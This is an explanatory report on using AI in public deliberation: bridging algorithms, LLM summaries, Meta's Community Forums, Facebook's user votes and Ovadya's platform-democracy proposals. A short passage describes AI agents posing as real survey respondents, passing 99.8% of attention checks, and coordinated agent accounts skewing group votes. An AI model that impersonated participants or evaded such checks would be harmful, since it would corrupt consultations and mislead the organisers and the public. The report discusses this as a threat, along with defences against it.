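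Each run began with a dialogue among 250 to 300 people, who learned about the issue and proposed rules. The software picked answers with high support in every demographic group, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses. The organisers chose among these drafts, experts revised the chosen clauses, and a second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the result. Finally, 1,000 people voted on it. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment, whereas a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

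Support for the final guidelines was 75% on medical advice, 78% on vaccines and 81% on conflicts, and at least 70% in every demographic group measured. Even the vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. People voted on whole texts, so these figures do not depend on the inference model. But they voted on one proposal with no alternative, and some of its clauses were easy to accept, such as trusting medical journals over drug companies when they conflict.

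Konya and colleagues also found that support rose after people evaluated the clauses one by one, which they treat as basic evidence of deliberation. The pilot had no comparison group, so the rise could also reflect growing familiarity with the text. The organisers selected the clauses and found the experts through personal networks, which gave them considerable influence over what the public could approve. Konya and colleagues describe the pilot as a proof of concept and list guidelines for real AI systems as future work.

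### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, used dialogues supported by AI to seek common ground among more than 100 peacebuilders. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that the organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three separate sides. Each side first held its own dialogue, and around 120 people then joined a common one.

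In the separate dialogues, each side said what it would not do and what it would not accept from the other. The answers partly matched. Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as unacceptable, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. Israeli participants also would not accept any justification of the 7 October attack. When facilitators reviewed this refusal, they worried it would stop people from discussing the attack's causes. They agreed on a distinction that voting alone would not have produced, between explaining the attack and calling it morally right.

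In the joint dialogue, GPT-4 condensed the answers with cross-group support into short statements in Hebrew, Arabic and English, and native speakers corrected them. The organisers worried that inference errors could wrongly exclude some answers, because one mistaken estimate for a small subgroup can make an answer's lowest score far too low. They therefore added a second selection method based on the Community Notes algorithm. They then asked participants to vote on every final statement, so that no votes had to be estimated. Each statement's score was the level of agreement on the side that agreed least, so a side with fewer participants had as much influence as the others.

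All five demands to world leaders reached at least 90% agreement on every side, including an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages (92%). Among five messages to people in the region, the lowest score was 84%, for ending the occupation and settlement expansion. The demands became a joint letter for the Alliance's advocacy. Konya and colleagues report no effect on governments, published only some of the results, and stress that these self-selected peacebuilders do not represent the two populations. The project shows that people already committed to peace work could agree on a text while the war continued and many of them doubted that they could.

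Konya and colleagues concede that scoring by agreement favours bland statements, a concern similar to Connor's about Polis. For example, "Recognize both sides' trauma" is easier to endorse than a specific border. They propose measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with its bridging score.

### Summaries and drafts by language models

The developers of Polis began testing language models because turning the results of one conversation into a report a mayor could use took dozens of hours of expert work. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, gave Claude statements from the 2018 Bowling Green conversation, in which 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. Claude sorted the statements into sensible topics, but in one summary it reported general agreement on "issues around traffic" without saying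 what residents wanted done about it. The model could read only a small amount of text at once, so the team had to summarise in batches and merge the results. Newer models can read far more but may still omit details that matter. The team ranked possible uses from safest to most speculative and put vote prediction last, although Remesh had already built its system around it.

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further with the "Habermas Machine", a language model trained to mediate. Members of a small group wrote their opinions, the model drafted statements for the whole group, and it revised the best draft after members criticised it. Participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Everybody in a group of about five can check whether the statement includes their objection, but in a consultation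 of five thousand, somebody has to decide which objections the model considers, and most participants will not notice if it leaves theirs out.

Recent work suggests that such omissions are a danger. Lequeu and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which different models gave minority views very different amounts of space and sometimes left them out entirely. Hafid and colleagues excluded ChatGPT from their comparison of selection rules because it sometimes returned two opinions when they had asked for one, an error that is much easier to notice than a missing minority view.

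Governments are adopting these tools anyway. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a joint study with the OECD of 50 cases in 22 countries, in which analysing and summarising contributions was among the most common uses. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation. Governments could sensibly use the saved time to let participants vote on the summary, as the peacebuilders did, and to link each claim to the statements behind it, as Small and colleagues suggest.

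### Simulated participants and false ones

Remesh estimates votes for real people who have voted on other answers and could correct the estimates. Some researchers want to replace the people as well. *CrowdLLM*, for example, is about "digital populations" built from language models, and the Bertelsmann study lists simulation among nine uses of AI in public participation.

Some evidence suggests that language models can predict what groups think. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* reports that a model's predictions of participants' votes were well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities matched how often people agreed. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) found that models predict collective opinion much better than they predict which answers are correct. But it also found that different models make similar errors, with correlations as high as 0.35 even on a test where shared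 knowledge could not explain them. If the errors of 1,000 simulated participants were correlated that strongly, their average would be no more precise than that of about three independent people. Simulation may help organisers find a confusing question before a consultation opens, but it cannot make the result legitimate, because the people who have to live with the decision have not taken part.

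AI agents that pose as real respondents are a more immediate threat. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an agent he built to take online surveys passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. An agent in a collective response system can also write statements, and its votes affect the model's estimates of how everyone else would vote.

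Remesh's random allocation gives some protection, since an agent cannot choose which answers to vote on, but small groups remain vulnerable. If 20 agents claim to belong to a group of 100 real people and reject an answer that 90 of them support, the group's agreement falls from 90% to 75%. In Polis, a few coordinated accounts could form an opinion group that would count as much as any other.

Bilich and colleagues recommended checking who participants are and having people inspect random samples of the data. Organisers can also invite people individually, as Taiwan did by text message in 2024, instead of publishing an open link. For regions without good survey panels, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues suggest using an online dialogue to produce the statements, then holding a final vote by a representative sample over the telephone or in person. They propose this to reach refugee camps and rural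 areas, but face-to-face interviews would also make it much harder for an AI agent to vote.

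## Platform democracy and Meta's Community Forums

Facebook and YouTube write rules on speech, advertising and privacy for billions of people in most countries. In *Towards Platform Democracy*, an October 2021 Belfer Center working paper, Ovadya asks who should have that power. Chief executives make most of the decisions now, although users never chose them and cannot remove them. Governments, some of them authoritarian, put pressure on these executives, often for partisan reasons. Even a democratic government may lack the constitutional power to regulate speech, and it has no mandate from users in other countries. Ovadya adds that many executives would rather not be responsible for these choices, because politicians may retaliate against any decision.

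Under platform democracy, Ovadya's proposal, companies would hand contested policy decisions to representative deliberative bodies of the people affected. He illustrates it with a "platform assembly" on political advertising on Facebook in the United States. Facebook would give a fixed sum to a neutral organisation, which would choose about 100 people by sortition and pay them for their time. They would spend one to three weekends learning from politicians, campaigners, academics and Facebook's own staff, and at least one more working out proposals and voting on them. Facebook would commit beforehand to adopting every recommendation with more than, say, 70% support, or to explaining in detail why it had rejected any with more than 50%. Ovadya thinks the process could take less than three months.

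The 70% threshold also protects against an unlucky draw. If the public would split evenly after the same deliberation, a random group of 100 would often produce a simple majority by chance, but it would produce a 70% majority less than once in ten thousand draws.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook had already tried letting its users decide policy changes by referendum. Under a rule it introduced in 2009, any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote of all users. Facebook promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users voted, and as advisory otherwise.

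Turnout never came close to the threshold. In April 2009 only 0.32% of users voted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three quarters of voters preferred the new policy documents to the old ones, and Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result. A vote in June 2012 drew about 340,000 people.

The last vote, in December 2012, was partly about whether to abolish the votes. Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012) reports that 668,872 people voted, or 0.067% of a billion users. About 589,000 of them opposed the changes, but the result would have bound the company only if about 303 million people had voted, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. This time Facebook did not waive the threshold. It said the system had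 rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012).

A critic at the Oxford Internet Institute called the vote a farce and argued that Facebook had deliberately set the threshold out of reach. The critic also said that Facebook would notify only the two million followers of its governance page, but Talking Points Memo reported that the company emailed more than a billion people. Better publicity would probably not have persuaded 300 million people to compare two long policy documents.

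A random sample removes the need for high turnout. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points whether the platform has a million users or a billion, and the group is small enough for the organisers to give each person time and information. But the company does not have to act on the sample's conclusions, whereas it did have to act on the user votes, at least on paper.

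### How a deliberative poll works

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began its Community Forums in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation that involved 257 people in five countries. It has run the larger forums as deliberative polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by the political scientist James Fishkin.

Polling firms survey a sample of the population and ask who would be willing to take part. The organisers invite some of the willing people and assign others to a control group. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked. Over a weekend they meet by video in groups of eight to ten. Software manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have said little, and intervenes if somebody is abusive. It also helps each group agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Afterwards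 the participants and the control group answer the original survey again. Because the control group hasn't deliberated, the organisers can use its answers to subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

A forum of 6,300 people needs about 700 groups of nine, which can all talk at the same time without 700 trained moderators.

### The forums from 2022 to 2025

In a December 2022 forum, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries rated 56 proposals on how far companies such as Meta should police bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in members-only spaces. The sample was meant to represent the world's social media users outside China, so it left out non-users who may still be affected by these services. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by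 Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Participants preferred mild remedies. If a space had repeated harassment, 78% wanted its creator to take a course in moderation, but only 43% wanted the platform to remove the space.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide AI chatbots. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) treat this as four independent deliberations because each country had its own sample and language. After deliberating, at least 78% of participants in every country accepted chatbots that use past conversations if users know about it and can read and delete their history. If users did not know, support was below 40% in every country.

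The October 2024 forum asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users, should personalise their behaviour and interact with people. Participants again accepted agents with memory if they came with transparency and user controls. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*).

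In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, mainly smart glasses, in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported on in June 2026. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. The lab compares participants with the control group only before the event, so its published figures do not show how much of the 13-point rise came from deliberation. The survey also asked who should decide how people use the glasses in public. After deliberation, 68% supported leaving it to individuals, 39% to government and 24% to companies. The options did not include a representative body of the kind Ovadya proposes.

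Meta lists another forum on AI agents from the same month, which it organised with companies including Microsoft and Oracle. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the 503 participants in India and the United States were cautious about using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to doing so if a person gave final approval.

### Checking one change of opinion

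The 2023 forum has the most detailed published figures. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even if the user is not informed. American participants' average rating of this proposal fell from 5.11 to 4.15, and opposition among participants rose from 36% to 52%. The control group, which did not deliberate, also lowered its rating, from 5.14 to 4.77. Subtracting that fall leaves a net effect of about −0.6, which is still statistically significant but more than a third smaller than the original change.

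In Germany, participants' rating of the same proposal fell by 0.91, which is highly significant in a before-and-after comparison. But the control group's rating also fell, by 0.45, and the difference between the two groups is not significant. Across all 36 items in the comparison, the American results contain four significant net effects, when chance alone would produce about two. Spain had eleven, Germany eight and Brazil seven. Deliberation did change some opinions, but the before-and-after figures alone overstate its effect.

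Recruitment narrowed the sample at several points. YouGov's panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It interviewed 16,344 of them, and about a third said they were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 people, and 1,545 (39%) took part. At these rates, only about 13% of those interviewed would have attended if the organisers had invited everyone interested. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, probably well above the share in the general population at the time.

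Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, and they call the participants highly representative, but this weighting cannot correct for an unusual interest in technology. The control group partly addresses this problem because its members had also expressed interest. However, they only had to complete a second survey, which 74% of them did, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from them. Before the event, American participants differed significantly from the control group on only one of the 36 items, but German participants differed on 13. For example, the German participants were less willing than the control group to let people use chatbots for romantic relationships. The claim that the results apply to the whole population is therefore better supported for the United States than for Germany.

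### Why these are not bridging systems

Community Forums may well increase understanding across divides. In 2022, 75% of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. In 2023, views generally converged between people who had used chatbots and those who had not.

Participants in Meta's Community Forums rate the organisers' proposals. They do not write statements for others to vote on, and no rule selects the proposals that opposing groups both support. One of Ovadya's principles for collective response systems is to put the group and its decision ahead of the individual. He notes that deliberative polls "may also arguably fail this test" because they focus on changes in individual choices. His platform assembly, by contrast, would end with a vote on proposals that its members had developed together.

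The published results allow a rough bridging analysis by country, ranking each proposal by its support in the country that supports it least. After the 2023 deliberations, 65% of Brazilian participants but only 32% of Germans supported using people's online activity to personalise chatbots. This proposal would rank far below chatbot memory that users can delete. The same analysis by political party or religion would require the individual responses.

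### Who sets the agenda and what Meta promises

Meta chooses the topics, and it chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. Meta says that a suitable topic is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects more than one product. Stanford helps write the briefing materials and publishes the results, which makes it harder for Meta to hide an unwelcome finding. But none of these forums has dealt with political advertising or what recommendation algorithms should reward, which are two of Ovadya's main examples. He suggested that an independent body, similar to the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, could choose the topics.

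The sponsor may also influence opinion through its choice of material. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was higher after the forum than before it. This could be because the briefings were favourable, or because people tried chatbots and found them useful. In the 2025 survey, a fifth of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

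Meta has promised little about what it will do with the results. It said in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems". Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, likewise wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that forums could "inform our long-term approaches". Meta does not have to act on a proposal, however many participants support it, or explain why it refuses. Taiwan's government at least promised to respond to each point of consensus from vTaiwan.

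Meta does credit the forums with several decisions:

- It says that the 2022 forum played a "direct role" in adding mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to its virtual-reality platform Horizon.
- Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that participants' views guided features such as notifications about AI activity, as well as the company's strategy on chatbot memory.
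- The same page says that the 2023 forum helped a product team to choose a more neutral default for AI agents.

The claim about mute assist is the most specific, since mute assist is an identifiable product. But it works in public worlds, while the 2022 forum focused on members-only spaces, and Meta does not say on its page about the forum what it decided about video access in those spaces. The other claims are harder to check because Meta might have introduced notifications and memory controls without a forum, and it has not published a record of what its teams intended beforehand.

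Its summaries can also be more favourable than the data. Broxmeyer wrote that the deliberations increased agreement with letting chatbots use past conversations, as long as people are informed. A majority in every country supported this, but average ratings fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and they rose significantly more than in the control group only in Spain.

When Stanford released the results of the 2024 forum, Meta promised to say more about how it used such findings, and Stanford planned calls to update past participants. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, does not name any product change that followed. It says that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", which is also Meta's plan.

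### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. The scale is modelled partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | None. The organisation decides alone. |
| L1 | It informs a decision. The organisation starts the process when it likes, sets the question and interprets the result. |
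| L2 | It produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision, as long as the decision is feasible and within its remit. |
| L4 | It makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a condition set in advance occurs. |
| L5 | It also decides when and how such processes take place. |

By these definitions, Meta's forums are at L1. Ovadya's assembly would reach L3 if a company bound itself to recommendations with more than 70% support. Facebook's user votes formally resembled L4, because 7,000 comments triggered a vote that could bind the company. In practice, the turnout requirement made the votes advisory.

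A higher level is not always better, because an organisation could bind itself to a poorly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn of this risk, so they also assess whether participants are representative and informed, whether the organisation can commit itself to the result, and whether the public trusts the process. The user votes gave potential power to a self-selected fraction of users, with no structured deliberation. The Community Forums have much better participation and deliberation but no power. To reach L2, a forum would also have to produce rules that Meta could implement as written, rather than average ratings of separate proposals.

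Anthropic's 2023 exercise with Polis came closer to producing such rules. A roughly representative group of Americans wrote and voted on principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and used the principles to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a deployed model. The link between what participants wrote and a technical decision is clearer here than in Meta's forums, which Meta said informed its strategy. The exercise also went further than the OpenAI-funded pilot on Remesh, which remained a proof of concept. Anthropic still decided what to use, so the exercise also fits L1.

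### Organised conflict and power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that researchers working on AI and democracy rely too heavily on sortition and deliberation, picturing disinterested individuals who meet, reason together and go home. Farrell writes in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that many people in AI would prefer a version of democracy that "gets rid of the politics". Farrell and Han argue that real democracies depend on parties, unions, churches and movements, whose members have interests of their own and stay together long enough to bargain over them. Losers keep taking part because they may win next time. One of their examples is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which doctors, patients and donor families argued over for a decade before reaching a compromise that most could accept.

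Meta's forums are open to this criticism. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, could urge Facebook's users to vote against the company's changes, even though the vote did not bind the company. A forum offers no opportunity for such a campaign. Its participants disperse after a weekend and have no organisation through which to object if Meta ignores them.

Defenders of sortition can reply that organised groups already have ways to reach technology companies, while most users belong to no group that speaks for them on chatbot memory or smart glasses. A lottery gives some of these people a say and stops the best-organised side from filling the assembly with its supporters. Organised interests also have a role in Ovadya's assembly, where politicians and campaigners would argue their case before the members vote. Farrell and Han themselves accept that citizens'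 juries can play a subsidiary role, and they think longer-lasting assemblies would plausibly do better.

This is a good defence of an assembly whose decisions the company has agreed to accept, but a weaker one of Meta's forums, because Meta has the most at stake, chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes can cost a company less than complying with regulation after the fact or being broken up under antitrust law. That gives companies a reason to share power, but equally a reason to hold forums that look democratic enough to keep regulators away.

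Permanent institutions might answer more of Farrell and Han's objection. *Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder, 2023) proposes several layers of councils that would help make platform rules and judge disputes under them. A permanent council could check a year later whether a company had kept its promises. But it would give lobbyists a fixed target, a problem that a group chosen by lottery for one weekend largely avoids.
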